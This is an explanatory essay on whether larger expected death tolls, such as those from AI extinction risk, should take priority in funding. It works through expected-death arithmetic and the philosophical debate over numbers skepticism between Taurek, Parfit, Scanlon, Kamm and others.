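# Whether larger numbers of expected deaths should count for more in AI risk priorities

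## What does it mean for numbers of deaths to count in AI priorities?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms some people, and some of the researchers who build it think it could one day kill everyone. Governments, companies and charities that want to reduce these dangers have limited money and staff, so they have to decide how to divide them. A common argument for putting human extinction first is that it would kill so many people that even a small chance of it matters more than a few certain deaths. An older debate in moral philosophy is about whether a rescuer who cannot save everyone should save the larger group. Most people think so, but some philosophers disagree. If they are right, a very large death toll may not be the reason for action that it seems to be.

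This choice comes up in ordinary budgets. In October 2025 ten American foundations committed $500 million over five years to giving people a stake in the future of AI. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* lists their fields as the arts, labor, democracy, education and security. The British government made a different sort of choice in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Independent reported that when the institute was founded in 2023, it covered every risk from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Under the new name it would no longer work on bias, and an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in the newspaper's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

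Real budgets rarely present as clear a choice between helping today's victims and preventing human extinction as philosophers' examples do. In the British case, the minister told UK Parliament that his department dealt with bias and discrimination through other programs, and the renamed institute was to work on crime and national security, which are different concerns from extinction.

Public argument about these priorities intensified in September 2026. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A day after that report, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all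 humans*, answered that AI is already causing harms and that constant focus on end-of-the-world scenarios has made things worse.

Many of the present harms in this dispute are not deaths. In an interview reported in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru named algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and the concentration of power in a few companies. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* points to other present dangers that are or could be lethal, such as drones in warfare and cyberattacks on hospitals. Weighing a death against an unfair loan decision involves judging how bad each harm is, which is a separate question from how many people suffer it. Comparing deaths only with other deaths helps show what numbers alone contribute.

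### Expected deaths

Anyone who wants to compare a certain harm with an uncertain one needs some way to bring the probability in. The usual way is to calculate expected deaths. Take each possible outcome, multiply the number of people who would die in it by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, and a 99% chance that it kills nobody:

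0.01 × 8,000,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 80,000,000

The expected number of deaths, 80 million, is an average weighted by probability. In one outcome 8 billion people die and in the other nobody does, so neither outcome involves 80 million deaths. If humanity could take the same gamble many times, deaths would average about 80 million each time, but it couldn't take the gamble again after 8 billion people had died.

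A disease certain to kill 80 million of the world's 8 billion people has the same expected deaths as a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. If nobody can tell in advance whom the disease will kill, each person's chance of dying is also 1% in both cases. However, the disease would leave 7.92 billion survivors, while with the AI risk either everyone or no one would survive. Someone who looks only at expected deaths has to treat the two as equally bad, but whether they are is a moral question.

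A funder can seldom eliminate a risk, so the relevant figure is usually the reduction in expected deaths. If a program lowers the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%, expected deaths fall from 80 million to 72 million. The program saves 8 million lives in expectation by giving a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 8 billion people. In the other 999 cases out of 1,000, it doesn't change how many people die, either because the catastrophe was never going to happen or because it happens anyway.

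*Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran, 2022) gives an example of the funder's choice. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for an operation for ten patients who will certainly die without it and will almost certainly all live with it. He can instead give the money to AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and his donation would halve that risk. Expected deaths in the country would fall from 100 to 50, so the research would save 50 lives in expectation, while the operation would save about ten.

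On that comparison, the research saves 40 more lives than the operation, but its figure of 50 is again an average. Arthur's donation to the research has a one in two million chance of saving 100 million people, and otherwise it saves no one. If he pays for the operation instead, ten people who would have died survive.

The same arithmetic works for some of the percentages in the news. Hubinger's figure of over 10%, multiplied by 8 billion people, gives more than 800 million expected deaths. Axios also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That figure shouldn't be multiplied by 8 billion, because a future can go very badly without everyone dying.

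Extinction risk is the chance that every human being dies. Existential risk is broader. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, as restated in *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025), covers anything that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to restrict its potential permanently and drastically. A world in which humans survive under the permanent control of machines would be an existential catastrophe, though it might involve few deaths. A disaster can also kill an enormous number of people without being an extinction or an existential catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* cites one proposal that a disaster counts as a global catastrophe once it kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion. The imaginary disease above would kill eight times that many people and leave 99% of humanity alive.

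### Three assumptions in the argument from numbers

The argument for giving extinction risk a very high priority often arrives in one piece. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía*, which is a Spanish-language paper on the ethics of the long-term future, sets out a typical version: if humanity survives, the number of possible future lives is astronomically large, and therefore even a small cut in the probability of an existential catastrophe does an extraordinary amount of good. That contains three separate assumptions:

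1. **Counting.** More people count for more: the size of a group is a reason to save it.
2. **Multiplying.** A decision-maker may multiply a number of lives by a probability and treat the product as the measure of what is at stake.
3. **Including future people.** People who may never exist belong in the total.

A person can accept that more deaths count for more without accepting that more expected deaths do. A lifeguard might always swim toward five drowning people rather than one, because five is more than one, and still think that Arthur should pay for the operation, because a one in two million chance is too small to outweigh ten certain deaths.

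There are at least two objections to multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by its death toll. One is that we don't have the probability. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* makes this objection to the recent percentages, calling them guesswork that a number makes look like mathematics. Axios reports, more mildly, that inside a laboratory a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If so, 800 million expected deaths is a much less reliable estimate than it looks.

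The other way is to accept the probability but dispute the rule. Some theories of rational choice give extreme outcomes less weight than plain multiplication would, and others ignore outcomes below some probability. *Mini summaries of GPI papers*, a set of forum notes on work from the Global Priorities Institute, describes a theory of each kind. According to the notes, the theory that ignores very unlikely outcomes favors the far future even more strongly than plain multiplication does. So rejecting plain multiplication is not enough to settle what a funder should prioritize.

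Including future people changes the size of the total most of all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares documented harms that affect thousands of people today with threats that could affect all future generations. Curran cites an estimate of at least 100 trillion people still to come, which its proponents call very conservative, compared with the 8 billion alive now. The figure of 80 million doesn't include these future people, and strictly it couldn't, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, and someone who never exists does not die.

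Whether that is a loss to anyone is disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) mentions one way to deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, which is to hold that creating additional people with good lives does not make the world better. Someone with this view could still multiply the number of deaths by their probability. She would leave out the 100 trillion future people and count the 8 billion alive today, so a 1% chance of extinction would still come to 80 million expected deaths.

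The other two assumptions build on the assumption that numbers of deaths count. If the difference between one death and a billion gives a rescuer no reason to prefer one rescue to another, then multiplying the billion by a probability or adding more people to it does not create such a reason. A view about whom to save with lifeboats and scarce drugs could therefore matter for AI policy.

### Numbers skepticism

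Numbers skepticism is the view that, when a rescuer cannot save everyone, the size of a group is not in itself a reason to save it. A numbers skeptic who can rescue either one stranger or five others sees no duty to rescue the five just because there are more of them. In a 1977 paper, the view's best-known defender, John Taurek, proposed tossing a coin. *Don't Count on Taurek* (2014) notes that even many philosophers who reject the idea that only total welfare matters think this goes too far.

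Otsuka's *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* names the view and states it carefully, but goes on to reject it. In his cases, a rescuer can save either a larger or a smaller number of innocent people from equally serious harm, with almost no sacrifice. Nobody else would prevent the harm if the rescuer did nothing, and everything else is equal (for example, nobody on either side is the rescuer's child). A conflict case is a choice in which saving some people means not saving others. If the options are to save A or to save both B and C, the skeptic denies that their greater number obliges the rescuer to save B and C.

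Otsuka's skeptic still agrees that a rescuer who can save one person or nobody must save that person. She also agrees that it would be wrong to save A alone when the rescuer could save both A and B, since saving both is better for B and worse for no one. She also compares the severity of harms, and would prevent one person's death rather than another's loss of the use of his legs.

The skeptic objects to aggregation, which means adding up different people's harms or benefits and using the total to decide what to do. She compares individual claims instead. A claim is one person's reason to be helped, and its strength depends on what that person stands to gain or lose. On her view, A, B and C have equally strong claims to be saved, and B and C have no additional combined claim that is twice as strong.

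Doubts about aggregation are more common than numbers skepticism, and a case from Curran shows why. A man lies unconscious on a railway track. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make every passenger very late. It seems that she must stop it however many passengers there are, even if their delays add up to more harm than one death. People who agree reject adding up many small harms to outweigh a large one, but this doesn't commit them to a view about five deaths against one, where every harm is the same size. Some moral theories allow adding when the harms are equal but forbid it in the railway case. Curran points out that even a theory that never adds harms need not imply that a rescuer may leave the larger group to die.

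The skeptic will not accept "50 is more than ten" as a reason for Arthur to pay for the research, just as she would not accept "ten is more than one" as a reason to pay for the operation if there were a single patient on the other side. She can still think the research has value. If Arthur had enough money for both, her own reasoning about A and B suggests that he should fund both, because the research would improve some people's chances and take nothing from the patients. Her disagreement with people who count the numbers begins when paying for the research means that the ten go untreated.

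## Why would anyone deny that saving more people is better?

The modern case for numbers skepticism starts with an example in which someone owns a small supply of a life-saving drug and six people will die without it. One of them needs all of it and the other five need only a fifth each, so the owner can save either the one or the five. Most people would say the drug should go to the five. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that their number is any reason to prefer them. He thought many people who disagreed with him already held other beliefs that supported his view, and held them more firmly than the belief that numbers count.

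Taurek borrowed the drug case from Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. In a companion case, five people could survive only if someone killed a sixth for his organs. The course notes *Taurek's Three Arguments* explain the difference between the cases through two virtues: charity, which responds to people's needs, and justice, which respects their rights. In both cases, charity gives more weight to the needs of the five than to the needs of the one. But killing the sixth person for his organs would violate his right to life, while in the drug case nobody has a right that rules out saving the larger group.

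Elizabeth Anscombe answered Foot in the same issue of the *Oxford Review*. She argued that if the owner gives the whole supply to the one, none of the five can complain that the owner has wronged him. Taurek also stresses in his paper that nobody could complain, though he had written it before he learned of her note.

However, a choice can wrong nobody and still be the worse choice. The five have no right to the drug, so the owner does them no injustice, but she may still have a good reason to help them. Anscombe seems to have allowed for this. *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) reports that Anscombe thought a rescuer could have an intelligible reason to save the many, even though he was free to save the few. Taurek made a stronger claim, which needed further arguments.

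### Does David have to give up his own drug?

Taurek first supposes that the owner knows and likes David, the person who needs the whole supply, while the five are strangers. He thinks the owner is allowed to save David, and he expects many readers to agree. The same readers tend to say that the owner must save the five when all six are strangers, because five deaths are worse than one. But knowing David does not make his death any worse compared with the other deaths. If the badness of five deaths creates a duty to save the five, it is odd that the owner can escape it just by liking David.

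Other duties are harder to override. If the five had a contract for the drug, the owner's fondness for David would not cancel it. An army doctor would be wrong to give the army's last supply to a foreign friend while five of its own soldiers died. Taurek concludes that either the owner acts wrongly in saving David, or nobody has a general duty to save the five.

Some readers will say that saving David is wrong, so Taurek changes the case to one where the drug belongs to David and someone tries to talk him into giving it away. This person tells him that his death would be very bad, but that five deaths would be far worse. David asks, "Worse for whom?" His own death would be worse for him. He would not expect any of the five to die for his sake, so he doesn't see why they should expect it of him. If they took the drug by force, they would be murderers, and David could defend himself.

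The argument then has three steps:

1. David may use his own drug to save himself.
2. Whatever David may do for himself, another person with no special obligations may do for him.
3. So another owner may give the drug to David, and has no duty to give it to the five.

The course notes call this the accomplice argument. If David may take the drug alone, he may surely take it with someone's help. And if the two may do it together, the helper can hardly be doing wrong.

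Parfit (1978) attacked the second step in *Innumerate Ethics*. Some permissions and duties are agent-relative, meaning they depend on who is acting. For instance, parents should give priority to their own children, but a stranger has no such duty to those children. David's permission to keep his drug may also be agent-relative, because without it morality would require him to sacrifice his life. Someone else who holds the drug would not lose her life by giving it away, so she can't appeal to the same justification.

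Taurek recognized what follows from his second step. Suppose B can save either his own arm or C's life. Many people think B may save his arm. Then suppose an outsider can save either B's arm or C's life, without losing anything herself. Almost everyone thinks she must save the life. Taurek's principle implies that she need not, and he accepts this. He even says he wouldn't expect anyone to give up an arm to save him.

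Taurek therefore disagrees with the more careful skeptic Otsuka describes, who ignores numbers but would still prevent a death before a lesser injury. That skeptic cannot use the accomplice argument, because it would also rule out saving one person's life before another's arm.

Taurek believes that people may favor themselves and that anyone else may favor them too. Parfit could think of nobody else who believed both. He thinks this also commits Taurek to saying that an outsider need not relieve one stranger's agony rather than another's minor pain. Taurek has some room to resist, because he says that when the gap between the losses is large enough, the person facing the smaller one ought to accept it. But his view still allows an outsider to save one stranger's arm rather than another's life, which is bad enough.

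Parfit's reply to the friend version depends on how close the friendship is. If David is only an acquaintance, Parfit thinks few people would give up the duty to save five strangers in order to keep the permission to save him. If David is someone the owner loves, losing him would be terrible for her, and a real duty can lapse when it demands too great a sacrifice. In Parfit's example, people ought to save a stranger's umbrella if doing so requires no sacrifice, but not if they would die doing it, even though the umbrella still has value. Contracts and military service are different because people who take on special obligations may have to honor them even at great sacrifice.

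I think Parfit has the better argument here. A limit on how much a person has to give up is not evidence that the people she could have helped count for nothing. It also gives an official or a foundation little reason to ignore the numbers when choosing which of two groups of strangers to help with money set aside for that purpose, since the chooser would not lose a life, a limb or a friend either way.

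### Worse for whom?

David's question also leads to an argument that doesn't depend on friendship or property. Taurek understands what it means for an outcome to be worse for David or for one of the five, but he says he can give no satisfactory account of an outcome that is simply worse, without reference to any person or purpose. If five deaths were worse in this impersonal way, everyone, including David, ought to prefer that David die. But Taurek sees no moral failing in David if he would rather live.

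Taurek also doesn't see the five deaths together as a larger loss than David's. Like David, each of the five would lose only his own life, and that loss would be no greater because four others were dying too.

Taurek makes the same point about pain. He thinks a stranger can't reasonably ask you to accept considerably worse pain to spare him some discomfort. If many strangers each face that same discomfort, none of them can give you a good reason to suffer for his sake. Taurek doesn't see how asking together would give them one, since slight headaches in any number of different people don't add up to a migraine that someone feels.

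Parfit replies that nobody who adds up suffering thinks that many headaches amount to a migraine. A person might judge that fifty slight headaches, over the years, would be worse for her than one migraine. She means that she would suffer more, not that the headaches would turn into a migraine. Likewise, there is more suffering if fifty people each have a headache than if one person does. An economist who thinks that one person's pain can never be compared with another's could reject this, but Taurek makes such comparisons himself when he writes of a pain many times more intense than the pains of fifty other people.

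Parfit found the same reasoning in C. S. Lewis, who argued that if two people in a room each have an equally bad toothache, nobody in the room has a toothache twice as bad, and that a million more sufferers would add no more pain. This is false as a claim about how much pain exists. Parfit suggests that Lewis may have meant a moral claim, that the pain of a million people is no greater an evil than the pain of one. This is also the most charitable way to read Taurek, since he can then admit that five deaths are more than one while denying that they matter more.

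Taurek's best support for the moral claim is a judgment many of his opponents share, that a rescuer should save one person from a terrible harm rather than any number of others from a trivial one, as with the man on the railway track and the late passengers. Taurek calls his view a natural extension of this judgment. If small harms to many people don't add up, it is unclear why large ones should.

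Another explanation, from Parfit, is that people want to help whoever would end up worst off. He tests it with a case in which one person with arthritis is about to go blind, and many blind people are about to get arthritis. Blindness is the greater harm, but anyone who isn't helped will end up with both conditions. If it no longer seems obvious that the one person should come first no matter how many others there are, then concern for the worst off explains why it seemed obvious before.

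It may not explain every case. Parfit imagines that many people spent yesterday in agony, while another person had only minor pain. Today the rescuer can spare that person a day of agony, or spare each of the many a day of minor pain. Anyone left without help will have had one day of each, so the single person would be no worse off than the rest. Someone who would still help him, no matter how many others there were, needs a different reason. She could say that large harms create more urgent claims than small ones, even when the small ones together make a worse outcome. She can then protect the man on the track without agreeing with Taurek about the drug, because all six people in the drug case face the same harm. The judgment about small harms therefore supports numbers skepticism much less than Taurek needed.

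Refusing to call any outcome worse also creates a problem. Parfit reads Taurek as assuming that, special obligations aside, the only moral reason to prevent something is that it would be worse than the alternative. On that assumption, if no outcome is ever worse, nobody has a reason to prevent even a disaster that harms everyone. Taurek could answer that the reason to save David is what dying would mean to David, whether or not his death would make the world as a whole worse. I think that is a good answer, but it also gives the owner a reason to save each of the five, and it leaves open what she should do with five such reasons on one side and one on the other.

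Parfit thinks a decent person can prefer the worse of two outcomes when the better one would require too great a sacrifice from them. So David can admit that five deaths are worse than one and still hope to get the drug that would save his life.

### Saving people and saving paintings

Taurek doesn't object to counting objects. If a fire threatened six objects that he valued equally, and he could save either the five in one room or the one in another, he would save the five, because together they would be worth five times as much to him. He thinks people who count lives treat human beings the same way, as valuable items that it is better to have more of.

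His concern for people is different. He says that human beings, as mere objects, would interest him about as much as toadstools. He cares about the loss *to* the individual rather than the loss *of* the individual. For example, he wants to save a man's arm because the man will miss it. Knocking an arm off Michelangelo's *Pietà* would also matter, but for some other reason, since a statue can't miss its arm.

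The course notes connect this to charity. A charitable person takes up the point of view of the person in trouble and helps him get what he would be trying to get for himself, rather than asking which result leaves the world richer. On this account, someone who counts lives has stopped being charitable and is acting more like a museum curator.

Taurek is right that it would be chilling for a rescuer to pull people out of the water to keep up the population. But a rescuer can care about each of the five for his own sake and also notice that there are five of them. Kieran Setiya, a philosopher sympathetic to Taurek, seems to concede this. According to Muñoz, Setiya thinks a stranger who gave equal weight to everyone's interests would save the greater number, because that meets more needs.

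Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, make the point with an example about promises. You have made six equally important promises to six different people, and through no fault of your own you can keep either five of them or only the sixth. It makes sense to keep the five, and you don't have to imagine that you made them all to one enormous person. The comparison isn't perfect, because people have a right to what someone promised them, while the six patients have no right to the drug. But it does show that counting what you can do for separate people doesn't require treating them as parts of a collection.

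### The separateness of persons

Taurek's arguments resemble a famous objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. John Rawls made this objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One person can sensibly accept a bad year in return for several better ones, since she lives through all of them. Rawls complained that utilitarians extend this way of choosing to a whole society, as if its members were a single person. Robert Nozick made a similar complaint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People go to the dentist because a little pain now prevents more pain later, but society is not a person who feels both one citizen's pain and another's relief. Sacrificing one citizen to benefit others uses that citizen for their sake, and nothing makes up for that citizen's loss.

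This idea, the separateness of persons, could support two different conclusions. One is that a benefit to you does not compensate me for a harm. The other is that harms to different people never add up to anything more important than the largest single harm. Taurek needs the second, but Rawls's and Nozick's examples mainly support the first.

Suppose that, in David's case, the owner gives the drug to the five. She can admit to David that nothing makes up for his death, and still say that each of the five would have lost just as much. She also hasn't taken anything from him, since the drug was never his. The organ case is different because someone would be using one person's body to keep others alive, so the separateness of persons gives a clear reason to object.

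Taurek's conclusion doesn't follow just from the fact that persons are separate. As Lang and Lawlor explain, it also requires the premise that if no single "super-subject" gets the benefit of all five rescues, then it isn't morally better to save the five. They agree that there is no such being, but they see no reason to accept the premise. When Taurek asks for whom it would be better to save more people, they reply that it would be better for the ordinary people who survive.

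*Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) suggests a position in between, that the losses of additional people should count for something even if they don't combine into a greater loss. The paper also compares ending a pain of a certain size for each of five people with ending a pain five times as large for one person. The total amount of pain is the same in both cases. Someone who takes the separateness of persons seriously can think that the larger pain is worse, because one person has to bear all of it, and also that it is worse for five people to be in pain than for one person to be in the same pain.

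I don't think Rawls's and Nozick's complaint establishes numbers skepticism, but it is a problem for anyone who says that a large enough benefit to some people makes up for what others lose. A funder who lets ten patients die to pay for research that may protect millions can't tell those patients that they are better off overall.

### Toss a coin, or choose freely?

If numbers give the owner no reason to save the five, she needs another way to decide who gets the drug. Taurek says he would probably flip a coin between David and the five, which would give each of the six a 50% chance of survival. He thinks this would best express his equal concern for all of them.

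If the owner saves the five, one person dies. If she flips a coin instead, the expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.

*Save the Five* distinguishes two versions of Taurek's position. On the randomizing version, the rescuer must give everyone an equal chance. On the simple version she may save either group without tossing anything. (Other philosophers have proposed lotteries that give larger groups better odds.)

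Tyler Doggett defends the simple version. *Save the Five* summarizes his reasoning roughly as follows. A rescuer who can save only one of two people doesn't have to save the happier one, or the one who is healthier and will probably live longer. In both cases she may pass up a larger total of well-being, and no one expects her to toss a coin first. Doggett thinks the choice between five people and one is similar enough that she has the same freedom.

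The similarity is questionable, because one person lives and one dies whether or not she picks the less happy person, but four more people die if she picks David. Someone could refuse to rank people by happiness because everyone's life matters equally, and save five lives rather than one for the same reason.

Philosophers also disagree about which version Taurek held. Many, including Otsuka, read him as saying that the rescuer must or should toss a coin. Others, including Doggett, Setiya, Muñoz, Lang and Lawlor, reject this reading and point out that Taurek only says what he *would* do. According to *Save the Five*, Lang and Lawlor had accepted the coin-toss reading in an earlier paper.

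The rest of his paper mostly supports them. Taurek lets the owner save David just because she likes him, so he can't believe that every rescuer owes everyone an equal chance. But he ends by asking whether a policy of always sailing to the larger group could reflect equal concern for each person, and he clearly expects the answer to be no. I suspect he thought a coin toss was the natural choice for someone who cares equally about everyone, but that nobody has a duty to care that way.

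Under the simple version, an AI funder could put all or none of its money into preventing extinction without doing wrong. But it would be doing wrong under the randomizing version if it always backed the larger group, because the smaller group would never have a chance of being saved.

Lang and Lawlor think that Taurek's preference for tossing a coin to decide whom to save undermines his objection to counting lives. In their example, a rescuer can save either Catherine on one rock or Jules and Jim on another. A coin toss is better for Catherine than no chance, but worse for Jules than the certain rescue he would get if the rescuer chose to save more people. For any one person, equal chances are just a middling result. They appeal because they are fair, which you can only see by comparing all three people. No single person enjoys that fairness. If Taurek can value it anyway, he can't reject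 the value of saving more people on the ground that nobody enjoys all the benefits.

I think this is a strong objection to anyone who supports tossing a coin for Taurek's reasons. Someone who holds the simple version can avoid it, since she never claims that equal chances are better. Lang and Lawlor conclude that giving everyone a chance and saving as many people as possible both have some value, and that a rescuer should sometimes do one and sometimes the other.

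Parfit also sees some value in tossing a coin, but he thinks the chance it would give David is too little to justify risking five lives. Likewise, if a rescuer could save either one stranger's life or another's arm, a toss would give the second stranger a chance too, but few people would risk a life for that. David is unlucky to be alone on his side, but a toss might only pass that bad luck on to the others.

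### Does equality require counting?

Taurek thinks a policy of saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for everyone, just as a policy of giving priority to managers or to people with an IQ over 120 would. Parfit replies in the last lines of his paper: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." On his view, we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person.

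For a long time, many philosophers treated this line as more or less decisive. Muñoz argues that it doesn't work. He treats the people in danger as voters who each vote for their own rescue. If the majority wins, the five get the drug, even though everyone's vote counts equally.

But a unanimity rule also gives everyone the same power. Under this rule, one option beats another only if every voter prefers it, so each person has a veto, and five vetoes have no more force than one. David prefers one rescue and the five prefer the other, so neither wins, and the rescuer may choose either. This is Taurek's view in the form of a voting rule.

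Both rules satisfy a condition called anonymity, which means that the result stays the same if voters swap preferences with each other. A dictatorship fails this condition, and so does a rule that gives some people two votes. Muñoz thinks anonymity captures what equality requires of a voting rule.

To get from treating everyone alike to counting numbers, Parfit also needs what voting theorists call responsiveness. This means that if two options are tied and one voter switches to one of them, that option must win. If six people are evenly split and one switches sides, majority rule produces a winner, but unanimity rule still gives a tie. However, a rule can treat everyone alike without being responsive. Many organizations require a two-thirds majority for important decisions, which gives no member more power than another. Under this rule, if five voters split three to two, neither side wins,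 and if one of the three then joins the two, there is still no winner.

Muñoz applies the same test to an argument by Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman. A commander can send armor to an outpost with five soldiers or to an outpost with one, and anyone without armor will die. The three philosophers say that she should come as close as she can to giving all six an equal share, which means sending it to the five. Whether that is closer to equality depends on the measure. If each soldier scores 1 with armor and 0 without, then on the usual geometric measure, armor for the five is 1 away from armor for everyone, and armor for the one is √5, or about 2.24, away. If distance instead means the largest shortfall any soldier suffers, it is 1 in both cases. Another measure of inequality adds up the differences between every pair of soldiers, and the total is 5 in both cases. Muñoz concludes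 that the argument rests on a duty to spread scarce goods widely, and that Taurek can treat people as equals without accepting that duty.

His conclusion also goes against Taurek. Majority rule passes the anonymity test, so a rescuer who saves the larger group isn't doing anything like ranking people by IQ. This choice seems unequal only to someone who already thinks that equal treatment means equal chances.

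I find this convincing, but it only removes one argument for counting. Gregory Kavka gave another in *The numbers should count*, which Muñoz describes as a forerunner of later attempts to defend counting by comparing the options two at a time. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices. Taurek admitted in a footnote that it wasn't obvious what he should say when the possible groups overlap. Muñoz suspects that no argument from neutral premises will settle the matter, but *Save the Five* claims to offer one, using cases in which nobody yet knows who is in which group.

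### One person against a million

Most people who reject numbers skepticism probably do so because of what it implies when one group is much larger than the other. Taurek says he would toss a coin between one person and fifty, because he can't see why merely adding people should change anything. Sanders extends the reasoning to one person against ten billion. Parfit says that if we could save one person or a million from the same harm, we should help the million. A coin toss would mean about 500,000 expected deaths, while saving the million would mean one. The simple version of numbers skepticism would also let the rescuer skip the toss and leave the million to die.

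Taurek partly explains why his view seems so outrageous. He thinks that when people imagine a huge rescue, they tend to picture a public service. He allows that a Coast Guard captain may have a duty to sail to the larger group, if everyone with a claim on the ship could have agreed to such a policy beforehand. People are much more forgiving of a private citizen who takes his own boat to the smaller group because people he loves are in it.

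The difficulty remains, though. If the private citizen knows nobody on either side, it still seems terrible for him to toss a coin and then sail past a million people. His ownership of the boat may explain why nobody can demand that he use it for them, but it doesn't make the two trips equally good.

The extreme case doesn't strictly refute Taurek, who knows that his view has this consequence and accepts it. Someone who agreed with all his earlier steps might accept it too. But his arguments have to be very strong to outweigh a judgment that nearly everyone shares, and his arguments from David's permission and the lack of a super-subject don't look strong enough. Even Muñoz, who defends Taurek against the charge of ignoring equality, finds the view extreme and "bordering on incredible".

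A moderate view mentioned by Muñoz avoids the worst of this. On this view, numbers count only when the difference between the groups is large, much as some votes require a two-thirds majority. Its supporters would have to say how large the difference must be, and why one extra person at that point should matter when the person before him did not. But people accept rough boundaries like this elsewhere, and the view fits the common feeling that two against one is a harder case than a million against one. It would do little to block arguments about extinction that rely on very large totals, since eight billion people against a few thousand is a large difference on any plausible reading.

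## Can the larger group win without adding up claims?

People who reject Taurek's view can accept aggregation and say that five deaths add up to a greater loss than one. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon wanted to show, without adding anything up, that the rescuer must save the larger group. Scanlon had a special reason to try because he defends contractualism. On that view, right and wrong depend on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and only individuals can object to a principle. Five people don't have a joint objection, so he can't appeal to one that is five times as strong as David's. Most moral philosophers accept a duty to save the greater number, but sound theoretical support for it is surprisingly hard to find, as Otsuka (2006) observes in *Saving lives, moral theory, and the claims of individuals*.

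### The tie-breaking argument

Doggett (2009) presents the argument in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* using three patients who each have the same amount to lose. Alan needs the rescuer's entire supply of a medicine, while Bob and Christine each need half.

A rescuer would have to save Alan if he were the only patient. If Bob also needed saving and she could save only one of them, she could choose either, because their claims balance. Now suppose she could save Christine along with Bob. A numbers skeptic thinks she may still choose either side. Scanlon imagines Christine objecting that the rescuer may then choose exactly as she would if Christine weren't in danger. Alan's life counts for something, since without him the rescuer would have to save the other two, and Bob's counts because it balances Alan's. If Christine's life matters as much as theirs, her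 claim should at least break the tie, and then the rescuer must save her and Bob.

This reasoning does not appear to involve adding one person's loss to another's. Alan's and Bob's equally strong claims balance each other, and no claim opposes Christine's. In Taurek's drug case, four of the five people would have unopposed claims.

Doggett denies that skeptics ignore Christine. On their view, once she is in danger, the rescuer may save her, and must do so if saving Bob. He also points out that people who count numbers sometimes give the same answer after a new person arrives. If Diane joins Bob and Christine, Kamm and Scanlon would still tell the rescuer to save the larger group, and nobody accuses them of ignoring Diane. If one extra patient joins Alan and another joins Bob, Kamm would toss a coin between the two pairs, just as she would have tossed one between Alan and Bob.

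Christine may still object that permission to give her half the medicine is little comfort if the rescuer may also give all of it to Alan. But she is now demanding responsiveness, the power to break a tie, and Muñoz thinks equal treatment doesn't require that. He notes that Taurek's view gives people the power to create a tie instead. Just by being in danger, Alan can turn a certain win for a million people into a tie. Henning (2023) argues that a rescuer should defer to the majority of those in danger, partly so that one individual can be decisive. Muñoz asks in reply why breaking ties should matter more than making them.

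### Does adding come back in?

Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, argued that the tie-breaking argument depends on the aggregation it was meant to avoid. In the words that Brooks (2002) quotes in *Saving the Greatest Number*, the claims on the larger side "together tip the balance". If Alan and Bob are equal weights on opposite sides of a pair of scales, adding Christine to Bob's side tips the scales only because Bob is already there. Christine alone would just balance Alan, so it is the group's combined claim that outweighs his.

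Alan could also insist on comparing people one at a time. Bob's claim is no stronger than his, and neither is Christine's, so both comparisons are ties. To get a different result, someone has to weigh Alan's claim against Bob's and then not count it against Christine's.

Brooks also reports a defense by Rahul Kumar, who denies that Bob benefits from a combined claim. Kumar thinks Bob is just lucky to be on the same side as Christine. But Christine is equally lucky to be on Bob's side, and it is hard to see how either could be lucky in this way unless their claims were combined.

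Doggett looks for a meaning of "balancing" that would avoid the problem and doesn't find one. If balancing is a series of steps the rescuer goes through in her head, it seems pointless, because she knows from the start which side has more people. If Alan's and Bob's claims really cancel out once Christine is in danger, the rescuer no longer has a reason to save Bob that comes from his own claim, and it would be strange if Christine's illness could take that reason away. The most natural reading is that Bob's and Christine's claims both remain and add up to something stronger than Alan's, as Otsuka said.

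Adding up claims has an odd result in another of Doggett's cases. Fred and George will die without a medicine, and the rescuer can save only one of them. George needs slightly less of the medicine than Fred, and the rest would save Helga's finger. If claims add up, George's life plus Helga's finger outweighs Fred's life, so the rescuer must let Fred die. Most people think the rescuer may still save Fred.

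Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, returned to balancing and tie-breaking in light of Otsuka's criticism. She argues that in cases like Helga's, taking away Fred's chance to live for such a small gain would show him too little respect. Doggett asks how large the gain would have to be. If Helga were about to lose her legs, most people would want the rescuer to save George and Helga, and Doggett suspects that they call a loss "big enough" only after deciding whom to save. This is a serious problem for anyone who adds every claim, however small. Someone who adds claims only when everybody faces the same harm can avoid it, but still has to explain why saving a finger can't break a tie.

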